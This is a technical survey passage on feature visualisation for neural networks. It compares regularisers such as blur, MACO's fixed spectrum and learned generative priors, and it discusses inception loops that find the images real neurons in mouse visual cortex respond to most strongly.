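A fixed spectrum with weak high frequencies might seem to rule out sharp edges, as blur does. It does not, because edges need surprisingly little amplitude at high frequencies as long as the phases line up. Take a row of pixels whose brightness switches between $-1$ and $1$, with a period of 64 pixels. If $p$ is the position in pixels and $\theta = 2\pi p/64$, the brightness is

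$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta + \frac{\sin 3\theta}{3} + \frac{\sin 5\theta}{5} + \dots\right).$$

The amplitudes fall as $1/f$, as in photographs. All the waves cross zero at the edge in the same direction, and each adds 0.125 per pixel to the edge's slope. The pixel grid has room for 16 of these waves, for a total slope of 2 per pixel, so the whole jump takes place within about one pixel. If the same 16 waves have random phases, they partly cancel, so a typical slope is only 0.35 per pixel and the row has irregular ripples but no edge.

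Gaussian blur lowers the amplitudes without changing the phases. One blur of width 1 reduces the slope of the edge from 2 to 0.8, and each additional blur reduces it further. MACO never lowers an amplitude, so it can form a sharp edge at any point in the run by aligning phases.

The same freedom allows fine noise. The constraint does not force phases to align along an object's outline, so a poor choice of phases gives texture with natural amplitudes. MACO limits the total amount of fine detail, while the network's gradient determines where it goes.

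### Preferences that a fixed spectrum hides

MACO fixes an image's amplitudes to those of the average photograph, but some units respond more strongly to images with a different spectrum. An image's total energy depends only on its amplitudes, so every MACO image has the same overall contrast and average brightness. MACO therefore cannot show that a unit responds more strongly to low-contrast images than to high-contrast ones.

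MACO also has difficulty with regular patterns. For a unit that responds to vertical stripes with a period of 8 pixels, the best image under a limit on total energy consists only of those stripes. MACO gives this frequency no more than its share in the average photograph, and the image must contain all the other frequencies too. The optimisation can gather the stripes into one patch, but patterns that have little to do with the unit fill the rest of the image. Øygard's unit for out-of-focus backgrounds would need an image with almost no fine detail, which MACO cannot produce, although some of the crops given to the network might contain a smooth area.

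A realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal what a network uses, especially when the network relies on spurious features.

MACO also provides a mask that fades out unimportant areas. It averages the gradients at each pixel, which the optimisation already calculates, over all steps and makes areas with weak gradients transparent. The mask can hide filler that the fixed spectrum forces into an image, but it cannot recover a different spectrum to which the network might respond more strongly.

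### Numerical comparisons

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on a ViT, on FlexiViT (a vision transformer that works with patches of different sizes) and on the convolutional network ResNetV2. For each, they made preferred images for 500 ImageNet classes. They compared MACO with the Fourier method and with optimisation in pixel space, which they call CBR. The Fourier method and CBR both used ten transformations from Lucid, the software released with *Feature Visualization*. Fel and colleagues left out learned priors because these would improve the realism scores in any case.

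It is unclear whether the comparisons included blur. Fel and colleagues base CBR on *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, and elsewhere they credit that paper with blurring the image at each step. But they describe CBR only in terms of pixel space and the transformations, and give no blur width. CBR's scores therefore don't show how well a well-tuned blur would perform.

They used two measures of realism. The plausibility score is the distance between a preferred image and photographs of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the set of preferred images with the set of photographs, using the last layer of another classifier. Lower is better for both.

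| Network | Measure | MACO | Fourier | Pixel space (CBR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Plausibility | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| ViT | Plausibility | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| ResNetV2 | Plausibility | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FlexiViT | FID | 230.7 | 250.3 | 247.1 |
| ViT | FID | 241.7 | 257.8 | 268.6 |
| ResNetV2 | FID | 312.7 | 318.2 | 346.4 |

MACO has the best score in every row. Its plausibility distances are 19% to 40% lower than those of the Fourier method, but its FID is only 2% to 8% lower. The Fourier method and pixel space differ less than one might expect from the enthusiasm for Fourier parametrisation. With the same transformations, their plausibility distances differ by 3% to 5%, and pixel space has a slightly better FID for FlexiViT.

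Both measures give better scores to images that resemble photographs, and MACO copies one property of photographs exactly, so these tests are partly circular. In a third, less circular test, Fel and colleagues showed the images to six other classifiers and counted how often the classifiers recognised the intended class. MACO did better than the Fourier method in all 18 combinations of network and classifier, by at least 11 percentage points. For images made from ResNetV2, the classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. The paper reports no pixel-space results for this test.

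These comparisons change the transformations along with the spectrum. An ablation on FlexiViT, in which the researchers removed the parts of MACO one after another, shows how much this matters:

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Activation of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO without mask or crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
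| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without any transformations, MACO is 4% better than the Fourier method on plausibility and 4% worse on FID. On these two measures, most of its advantage therefore depends on the crops and the noise. Fel and colleagues conclude that the Fourier method benefits less from transformations, but they gave it different ones. A run of the Fourier method with MACO's crops and noise would separate the two effects, and they do not report one. (The plausibility distances for FlexiViT are also less than half those in the main comparison, which the paper does not explain, so figures from the two tables are not comparable.)

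Without the transformations, both methods produce images that are less realistic but activate the unit more strongly, as the last column shows. Images from the complete version of MACO still activate it more than those from the Fourier method with transformations.

### A test with people

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict what a network will do. They recruited 191 participants online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw two copies of the same photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and had to choose the copy that activated a given class unit more strongly. The 57 choices covered 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

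One group saw four preferred images from the Fourier method beside each pair. Two other groups saw MACO images, one with the transparency mask and one without, and a control group saw none. In a pilot with 42 people, even the control group had been right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

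Participants who saw MACO images did significantly better than both the control group and the Fourier group. Compared with the control group, their log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were higher by 0.92 without the mask and 0.69 with it. These differences would raise a 60% success rate without images to about 79% and 75%, respectively. The mask made no significant difference, and the Fourier group did not differ significantly from the control group.

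The last result is weaker evidence against Fourier images than it sounds. The published differences imply that the Fourier group outperformed the control group by about 0.26, or 66% instead of 60% in the same example. The study was too imprecise to distinguish this from chance. Participants found the ViT hardest to predict overall. The study had no group that saw blurred images and none that saw real photographs, which earlier research had found more useful than 2017-style images.

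### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use MACO, total variation and gradient filtering for more than visualising single units. Several apply them to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable thing, whereas an ordinary unit may respond to several.

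*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses MACO to explain individual decisions in words. The method finds the six units that contributed most to a classification and makes one MACO image that maximises the sum of their activations. It then searches a list of descriptions for those that best match the image. For a photograph of a cat on a cushion, it returned "whisker spots", whereas an earlier method that used the whole photograph returned "cushions".

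Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the classifier assigned each image to the class it was meant to explain. It did so for 92% of the images from ResNet-50 but only 11% of those from a ViT. When they maximised features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the ViT's own units, the ViT's figure rose to 99%. Both cases used MACO as the regulariser, so the improvement came from the choice of what to maximise. For a self-supervised ResNet-50, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 79% to 48%. An image can pass this test without being legible to a person.

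*SALVE* optimises pixels instead of Fourier coefficients, using total variation and random transformations. For a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with golf balls in ResNet-18, the image developed from noise into circular shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

Assumptions about natural images are less reliable outside ordinary photography. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained a network on more than 100,000 microscope images of human nerve cells, some with mutations that cause Parkinson's disease. They used activation maximisation to check what their sparse-autoencoder features represent, and the resulting images showed structures such as mitochondria clustered around the nucleus. They avoided Gaussian blur as a training augmentation because it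 can destroy subtle textures in cells. A strong blur during activation maximisation could hide the same textures. MACO would need a spectrum measured from microscope images, since ImageNet's average spectrum describes a different kind of image.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualise units inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. Instead of the pixels, they optimise the latent, the compressed version of the image that the model works on. At each optimisation step, they take the Fourier transform of the gradient, divide each coefficient by its frequency and transform the result back. With plain gradient steps, this "spectral filtering" would be equivalent to a Fourier parametrisation with $s = 1/\sqrt{f}$, which is gentler than $s = 1/f$. They use Adam, however, so the match is only approximate.

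They also tried total variation and a Gaussian blur of the gradient that weakens during the run. They adjusted one group of settings at a time and judged the results by eye, mostly on six units and six sparse-autoencoder features. Spectral filtering improved the images for four of the six units and worsened them for one, where it washed out the colours. For the autoencoder features, it was never worse than no filtering.

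The long runs in these tests bear on the question *Feature Visualization* left open. With spectral filtering on, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 gave clear images, but 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the same rate produced visible high-frequency artefacts. Filtering the gradient had delayed the noise without preventing it, so part of the regularisation in this case came from stopping early.

For units, Szokalski and Modrzejewski kept mild total variation and gradient blurring alongside the spectral filter. They switched both off for autoencoder features, because even the weakest total variation penalty they tried began to wash out the structure. The starting image mattered more than any of these filters. They normally started from an image that the diffusion model had generated while they artificially strengthened the chosen unit or feature. In tests they ran before choosing the filter, every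 image that started from random noise remained noise.

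## Learned image priors: generators and diffusion models

Blur, total variation and MACO's fixed spectrum each rest on a simple statistical assumption about photographs. A learned prior comes from a generative model, a network trained on photographs to produce new images like them. One probabilistic formula covers both kinds of prior and shows which properties of photographs blur leaves out.

### Activation maximisation as sampling

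Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, begin with the joint probability of an image $x$ and a class $y$:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the image prior and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the class. For a fixed class $c$, Bayes' rule makes the probability of an image given the class proportional to this product. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the search can follow two gradients:

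$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(y=c \mid x)}{\partial x} + z.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards photographs in general, and the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to class $c$. The last term, $z$, is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon_3$, which helps the search visit different images. The rule comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution. The full algorithm sometimes rejects a step, but deciding when requires the value of $p(x)$ itself, so Nguyen and colleagues accept every step.

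Older methods are special cases. Unconstrained ascent has $\epsilon_1 = 0$, which amounts to treating all images as equally probable. L2 decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the average image. Blur, total variation and jitter are rough substitutes for the $\epsilon_1$ term. None of these methods adds noise, so their results vary only with the starting image, and different starts often lead to similar images.

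The formula also helps in choosing which output to maximise. Earlier researchers had found that maximising a class's raw score worked better than maximising its probability. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of its logarithm times the probability. For one of 1,000 classes, the probability may be about 0.001 at the start, so the ascent hardly moves. Maximising the logarithm removes this factor and still takes the other classes into account, whereas maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to also activate the unit for "impala", a similar antelope.

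### The prior that blur implies

Blurring the whole image is approximately a penalty on squared image gradients. Interpreting this penalty as $-\log p(x)$ and writing it in terms of Fourier coefficients gives

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{\omega} \omega^2\,|X(\omega)|^2\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. Every coefficient then has its own Gaussian distribution, with a power proportional to $1/\omega^2$ and therefore an amplitude proportional to $1/\omega$. Photographs have roughly the same spectrum. (The prior does not constrain overall brightness, which has frequency zero.)

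A random draw from the prior has amplitudes of about $1/\omega$, whereas the earlier $1/f^2$ result for constant blurring describes the optimum of gradient ascent. This optimum balances activation against the penalty, and if the gradient has the same amplitude $A$ at every frequency, it is $X(\omega) = A/(\mu\omega^2)$. The most probable image under a prior can also be very unlike a typical one. For example, with no unit to activate, the most probable image under this prior has a single uniform colour, while random draws look like clouds.

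An actual Gaussian blur also penalises higher derivatives, so images drawn from its prior have less fine detail than photographs. For a blur width of 1 pixel, stripes with a period of 32 pixels typically have about 4.3 times the amplitude of 8-pixel stripes and 84 times that of 2-pixel stripes. In an image with a $1/f$ amplitude spectrum, these ratios are 4 and 16.

The more serious shortcoming is that the formula does not include phases. Replacing the phases in a photograph of a pepper with random ones would turn it into a cloudy pattern, yet the prior would assign both images the same probability. Blur can correct the balance between coarse and fine detail, but edges and objects depend on how the phases align, and that alignment has to come from the unit's gradient. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes blur and similar priors as matching only local statistics. Blur's prior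 also relates distant pixels, but only in pairs, and pairwise correlations cannot specify that a pepper has one stem.

Total variation is somewhat better in this respect. A row of 64 pixels, joined end to end, that switches between $-1$ and $1$ has two jumps of height 2, so its squared differences add up to 8 and its absolute differences to 4. Scrambling the row's Fourier phases leaves the squared sum at 8 but raises the absolute sum to about 18, so only total variation favours the row with clean edges. But total variation still compares only adjacent pixels, so it cannot measure whether several edges form one object.

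### From blur to a trained denoiser

Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for real photographs, but the update needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder can estimate this. Researchers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$ to photographs and train a network $R$ to recover the originals. If the noise is small and the network has learned the task well,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x)-x}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

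Noise usually makes an image less plausible, so the correction $R(x) - x$ points back towards plausible images. In the update, the $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image part of the way towards its denoised version.

A smoothing filter is a denoiser too. For images drawn from the squared-gradient prior, the best possible denoiser multiplies each frequency by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \mu\sigma_n^2\omega^2},$$

which is the Sobolev filter that Baust and colleagues proposed, with $\gamma = \mu\sigma_n^2$. Smoothing would be the ideal operation if photographs had no structure beyond their spectrum. Because they do, a trained network can in principle remove noise next to an edge without softening the edge.

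The first attempt, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained a four-layer denoising autoencoder on ImageNet and applied it directly to pixels, did not achieve this. The images became blurry during the run and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. A learned prior does not automatically improve on blur, and the more successful methods of 2016 did not optimise pixels.

### Searching the codes of a generator

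Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM) in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). A generator $G$ turns a code $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. The search changes the code and leaves both the generator and the network under study fixed:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left[\,a(G(h)) - \lambda\|h\|\,\right].$$

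The codes come from CaffeNet's sixth layer, whose activations describe the image as a whole. Dosovitskiy and Brox, who both worked on DGN-AM, had earlier trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from their codes. Each reconstruction had to resemble the photograph in its pixels and in its activations in CaffeNet's fifth layer. It also had to fool a discriminator that tried to distinguish reconstructions from photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the discriminator in later tests, the images became blurrier.

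At each step, the program computes the image $G(h)$, passes it through the network under study and backpropagates the gradient of the activation through both networks to the code. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.005. The program also keeps each number in the code between zero and three times its standard deviation over real photographs, which substantially improves the images.

The method can be compared with gradient filtering. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each pixel value changes with each number in the code. If $g$ is the pixel gradient, a small plain step in the code changes the image by approximately

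$$\Delta x = \eta\,JJ^{T}g.$$

Blur and the Fourier parametrisation also multiply the gradient by a matrix, but theirs is fixed and weakens fine stripes everywhere. The generator's matrix, $JJ^{T}$, depends on the current image. It limits changes in the image's 154,587 colour values to at most 4,096 independent directions, about one for every 38 values. One direction might change the colour of a whole bird, whereas pixel noise would require thousands of unrelated changes that the generator has not learned to make.

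Codes from the sixth and seventh layers gave much more coherent objects than codes from the third and fifth, and the sixth layer worked best. Generators for the third and fifth layers reconstruct photographs more accurately, but in activation maximisation they produced the same repeated fragments seen with blur and total variation. The researchers suggest that each number in these codes affects only a small area, so the search cannot easily control how many objects, such as robins, appear in the image.

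The evidence that DGN-AM's images are more recognisable is a side-by-side comparison with the published results of earlier methods, including the blurred images of Yosinski and colleagues, in categories for which those results were available. DGN-AM's images had more natural colours and showed whole objects, but *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* calls this a subjective judgement. The researchers also chose the image-quality settings by eye, though they did publish 120 randomly chosen results, some of which show patches of dog fur instead of a dog. The difference in global structure is large enough to be convincing without a numerical score, but nobody measured how much a better-tuned blur could have narrowed it.

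The generator worked well for another network with nearly the same architecture, trained on 205 types of scene. It worked less well for GoogLeNet and worse still for the 50-layer ResNet, which differs more from CaffeNet. The researchers could not tell whether the mismatch in architecture or the greater depth was responsible. If it was the mismatch, a poor image of a ResNet unit would reflect the choice of generator more than what the unit has learned, which would make comparisons between networks unreliable. Human and animal faces also came out badly for some hidden units of CaffeNet itself.

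### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM's images lacked variety. For the "cardoon" unit, nearly every image was a close-up of one plant against a green background. These images resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most, but varied far less than random photographs of cardoons.

Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to the crude prior on the code, which was only a penalty and a range limit. Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN) replace it with a learned one:

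$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \epsilon_1\,(R(h)-h) + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(y=c \mid G(h))}{\partial h} + z.$$

A separate denoising autoencoder for codes brought little improvement. The best version computes $R(h)$ by generating an image from the code and passing it back through CaffeNet to get a new code. This tends to make unrealistic codes more realistic, because the generator has learned to produce only plausible images.

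The strength of this term, $\epsilon_1$, has to be chosen carefully. With $\epsilon_1 = 0$, a run for the "planetarium" class stayed at nearly the same picture. A small value let it move from one planetarium to another, and a large one produced generic images that no longer showed the class. The researchers settled on $\epsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$ and $\epsilon_2 = 1$, with noise of only $10^{-17}$. With such unequal weights and almost no noise, the method does not strictly sample from $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, though the formula is still a guide to its design.

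A separate classifier, Inception, recognised the intended class in 59.6% of PPGN images and 76.1% of real photographs. The PPGN images were also less varied within each class, scoring 0.23 on average against 0.10 for photographs, on a scale where lower means more varied. These figures show that PPGN was a good image generator for its time, but they do not measure its advantage for feature visualisation, because the comparison includes neither DGN-AM nor any hand-made prior.

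The variety of PPGN's images can reveal more about a hidden unit than a single image would. For a fifth-layer unit of AlexNet that earlier work had identified as a face detector, PPGN produced human faces, dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets.

### The smallest departure from natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a distribution of images instead of a single best one. They want images that activate a unit strongly on average but otherwise differ as little as possible from natural images. If $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $q$ the new one, they solve

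$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_q[a(x)] \ge m.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is the average of $\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ over images drawn from $q$. It is zero when $q$ and $p$ are the same. The constraint is "soft" because only the average activation has to reach $m$, so individual images may fall below it.

When $m$ is above the average activation for natural images, the solution is

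$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ is just large enough for the average activation to equal $m$. To see that this is the minimum, take any other distribution $q$ with the same average activation. Substituting the formula for $q_\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta m - \log Z(\beta).$$

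The last two terms are the same for every such $q$, and the first is smallest, at zero, when $q = q_\beta$.

The gradient of $\log q_\beta$ is the gradient of the log prior plus $\beta$ times the gradient of the activation. This is the rule from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, with the activation in place of the log-probability of a class. The newer paper adds a reason for combining the two terms this way.

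Suppose, for example, that a unit's activation across natural images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising the average activation to 2 with the soft constraint gives a divergence of 2 from the distribution of natural images. Keeping only the images above a threshold, as a search for top photographs does, would require a threshold of about 1.57 to reach the same average, and would give a larger divergence of about 2.85.

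For $p$, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many steps. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, adds a push towards higher activation at each step:

1. From the current noisy image $x_i$, the diffusion model predicts the finished image, $\hat{x}_0$.
2. The sampler moves to a slightly less noisy image, as it would without a unit to activate.
3. It calculates the unit's activation for $\hat{x}_0$ and shifts the new image along $\beta\,\partial a(\hat{x}_0)/\partial x_i$, multiplied by a step size.

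Using the predicted image avoids running the unit's network on heavy noise, but it is an approximation. Many finished images could develop from the same $x_i$, and an exact calculation would average $e^{\beta a}$ over all of them. The method is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

The researchers tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision network trained on images without labels. They visualised features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer. DiffExplainer optimises the text prompt of a diffusion model. A prompt can steer the model only towards images that its text input can express, and many internal features don't correspond to any short description. The researchers adjusted all three methods to reach about the same activation as each feature's top four photographs.

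For 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, the researchers calculated two automatic scores of image quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM. They also ran a pilot study with four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. For each feature and method, the raters received four images without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear the shared concept was from 1 to 4. The researchers then compared numerical representations of the descriptions' meaning to measure how much they differed, giving more weight to descriptions with high clarity ratings.

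| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP (higher is better) | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| NRQM (higher is better) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Spread of descriptions (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.251 |

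EnergyDPS has the best score on every measure of quality or clarity. On NRQM, though, its lead over DiffExplainer is negligible. (The text of the paper calls its NRQM score comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, which is the reverse of what the numbers show.)

The human ratings are the strongest result, with EnergyDPS ahead by almost a full point on a four-point scale. The AI raters also put EnergyDPS first, but by less, and Gemini rated MACO well above DiffExplainer, while the human raters saw almost no difference between the two. Automated ratings alone would therefore have been a less reliable measure of the gaps between methods. EnergyDPS's spread of descriptions is 5% lower than DiffExplainer's, a small improvement.

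These measures favour natural-looking images, which a diffusion model produces by design. A high clarity rating also does not show that the raters named the right concept. The study did not test blur or total variation. Its raters also did not judge the top photographs, so it does not show whether EnergyDPS produces clearer images than a simple search through a dataset would find.

### What the generator supplies

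Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their work on MACO because, they argue, one cannot separate what the network under study contributed to an image from what the generator contributed.

The formula for $q_\beta$ makes this objection precise. Divide the content of an image into the part $u$ that affects the unit and the part $v$ that does not. Then

$$q_\beta(u,v) = \frac{p(u)\,e^{\beta a(u)}}{Z(\beta)}\;p(v \mid u).$$

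The activation changes only how often each $u$ occurs. Given $u$, the prior alone determines the rest. If a unit responds only to beaks, an ideal sampler will still draw complete birds, because beaks in photographs almost always belong to birds. The images would activate the unit strongly and look natural, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects birds.

Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with a second score, which measured how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. As this score rose from about 4 to 41, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content of the images changed markedly. The researchers present this as a warning against adding outside objectives. It also means that very different images can activate the same feature about equally, so something other than the activation must determine which one is produced.

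Fel and colleagues' objection applies to every regulariser. Zhou and colleagues point out that any penalty acts as a substitute prior, so the result always mixes the feature with the image properties the penalty favours. Fel and colleagues describe frequency penalties and random transformations as faithful because they depend only on the network under study, but blur adds an assumption about smoothness and MACO adds the average spectrum of ImageNet. No method avoids a prior, since unconstrained ascent treats all images alike and returns noise.

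The reply is correct, but priors are not all equally risky. Blur has one main setting and adds softness, which a viewer can learn to discount. A generator trained on more than a million photographs can add a body, a background or a typical pose, and these look like things a unit might have learned. Nguyen and colleagues concede in their 2019 survey that a powerful prior is more likely to produce misleading images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural.

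One way to separate the generator's contribution from that of the units is to keep the generator fixed and change what the units have learned. Nguyen and colleagues did this for DGN-AM by training three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered copies of the same photographs. They cut each copy into quarters and rearranged them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 3 for the third.

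Although trained only on ordinary photographs, the generator produced images with cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail for the altered classes. Images for the ordinary classes in the same networks often looked normal. The prior was therefore flexible enough to show features that it would not produce on its own. The blurred classes are especially informative because, under a blur constraint, soft images could have come from either the constraint or the units. With the generator, the contrast between sharp and soft images had to come from the units.

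A second experiment examined why DGN-AM still produced scattered and off-centre objects for some classes. The researchers took five such classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", and moved the few photographs with a complete, typical view into new classes. Such views made up only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs, compared with 31% for table lamps, which DGN-AM usually drew whole. After retraining, the units for the new classes produced whole buses and standing cats, while the others still produced partial views. This supports the view that DGN-AM's fragments partly reflect the training data.

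Both experiments altered whole photographs and relied on visual inspection, so they do not rule out smaller additions by the prior, such as the body behind a beak. A stricter test could train a network on a class of beaks pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, then run blur, MACO and a generator on that network and count how often each produces a whole bird. This would give an error rate for each prior.

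For an existing network, the direct test is to remove the suspected addition and measure the response again. The 2019 survey describes how Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to search for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches without birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. In the beak example, if erasing the body leaves the activation unchanged, the generator supplied the body.

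## Preferred images for neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists use activation maximisation to find out which images make a neuron in the visual cortex respond most strongly. A brain does not supply a gradient, because nobody knows all of its connections and their strengths. The usual procedure therefore replaces the neuron with an artificial network for part of the work:

1. Researchers show an animal thousands of photographs and record how strongly each neuron responds.
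2. They train a network to predict these responses from the photographs.
3. They optimise an image to maximise the network's prediction for one neuron.
4. They show this image to the animal and record the real response.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues named this cycle an inception loop in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). Researchers still use it. For example, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) applies it to neuronal invariance, meaning the changes to an image that leave a neuron's response the same.

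The last step tests a regulariser in a way that image classifiers do not offer. With a classifier, the network that supplies the gradient is also the network under study. If noise activates its "gorilla" unit, the unit really does respond to that noise, even if people cannot interpret it. With a neuron, noise may raise only the prediction. Let $\hat r(x)$ be the predicted response to an image $x$ and $r(x)$ the real one. Then

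$$r(x) = \hat r(x) + e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the model's error. Gradient ascent looks for a high $\hat r$, so it tends to find images for which the model is too optimistic. Suppose that 1,000 different images would excite the neuron equally, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. On average, the image with the highest prediction would then overstate the real response by about $3.2s$.

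A regulariser can reduce this error by keeping the search close to photographs like those on which the model was accurate. If the regulariser is too strong, it excludes images that the neuron prefers. Both failures lower the neuron's real response, so they can be detected by recording from the neuron.

### Mouse primary visual cortex

Walker and colleagues studied the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five awake mice while showing them 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. They then trained a convolutional network to predict the responses, taking into account the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Its predictions reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the neurons' variability allows.

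The optimisation started from random noise. After every step, the program blurred the whole image with a Gaussian whose width shrank during the run, as in Øygard's recipe. It also scaled each frequency $\omega$ in the new gradient by a factor proportional to $\omega^{-2\alpha}$. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.1$ by looking at the images. This filter weakens stripes with a period of 2 pixels to 57% of the strength of 32-pixel stripes, compared with 0.4% for a $1/f$ Fourier parametrisation with plain gradient steps. The gradient filter was therefore mild, and most of the smoothing probably came from the image blur, whose widths the methods section does not give.

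As a third kind of smoothing, the researchers averaged the gradients of four networks that they had trained from different random weights. If the noise in the four gradients is independent, averaging halves it, while any pattern that all four networks have learned keeps its full strength. Averaging makes sense for a neuron because each network is only an estimate of it, whereas an average over four classifiers would not describe any one of them.

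The preferred images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures. In a classifier's preferred image, a checkerboard could easily be an artefact of strided convolutions. Textbook accounts of V1 predict a simpler preferred image, a Gabor pattern, which is a patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. Walker and colleagues could test their images against alternatives such as Gabor patterns in the same neurons.

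They used four controls. The first was the preferred image of a linear version of the network, made with the same smoothing. The second was the Gabor pattern with the highest predicted response. For the other two, they masked 5,000 new photographs to show only the region covered by the preferred image and chose the one with the highest predicted response. They showed this photograph both with and without the mask. The preferred images, linear images, Gabor patterns and masked photographs all had the same average brightness and contrast.

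| Control | Neurons tested | Stronger response to preferred image | Significantly stronger to preferred image | Significantly stronger to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Masked photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The preferred images did better than every control in most neurons, though for many individual neurons the difference was not significant. The comparison with linear images may be slightly unfair, because smoothing moves an image away from the linear model's true optimum, which is the filter itself. But the Gabor patterns were not smoothed, and the preferred images outperformed them even more clearly. The smoothed linear images lacked the fine detail of the preferred images, so smoothing cannot have created that detail.

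From the V1 neurons that both models predicted fairly well, the researchers chose the 150 per mouse for which the convolutional network most outperformed the linear one. This selection favours neurons with complex preferences, so the results show that many V1 neurons prefer something other than a Gabor pattern, but not how common such neurons are.

All the preferred images were made with the same smoothing, so the experiment does not show how much the blur helped. To find out, researchers would have to show the animal several images for each neuron, each made with a different blur width. Still, the experiment shows that a mostly hand-designed constraint, combined with averaging over networks, can produce images that excite real neurons more than well-chosen photographs do.

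### Macaque area V4

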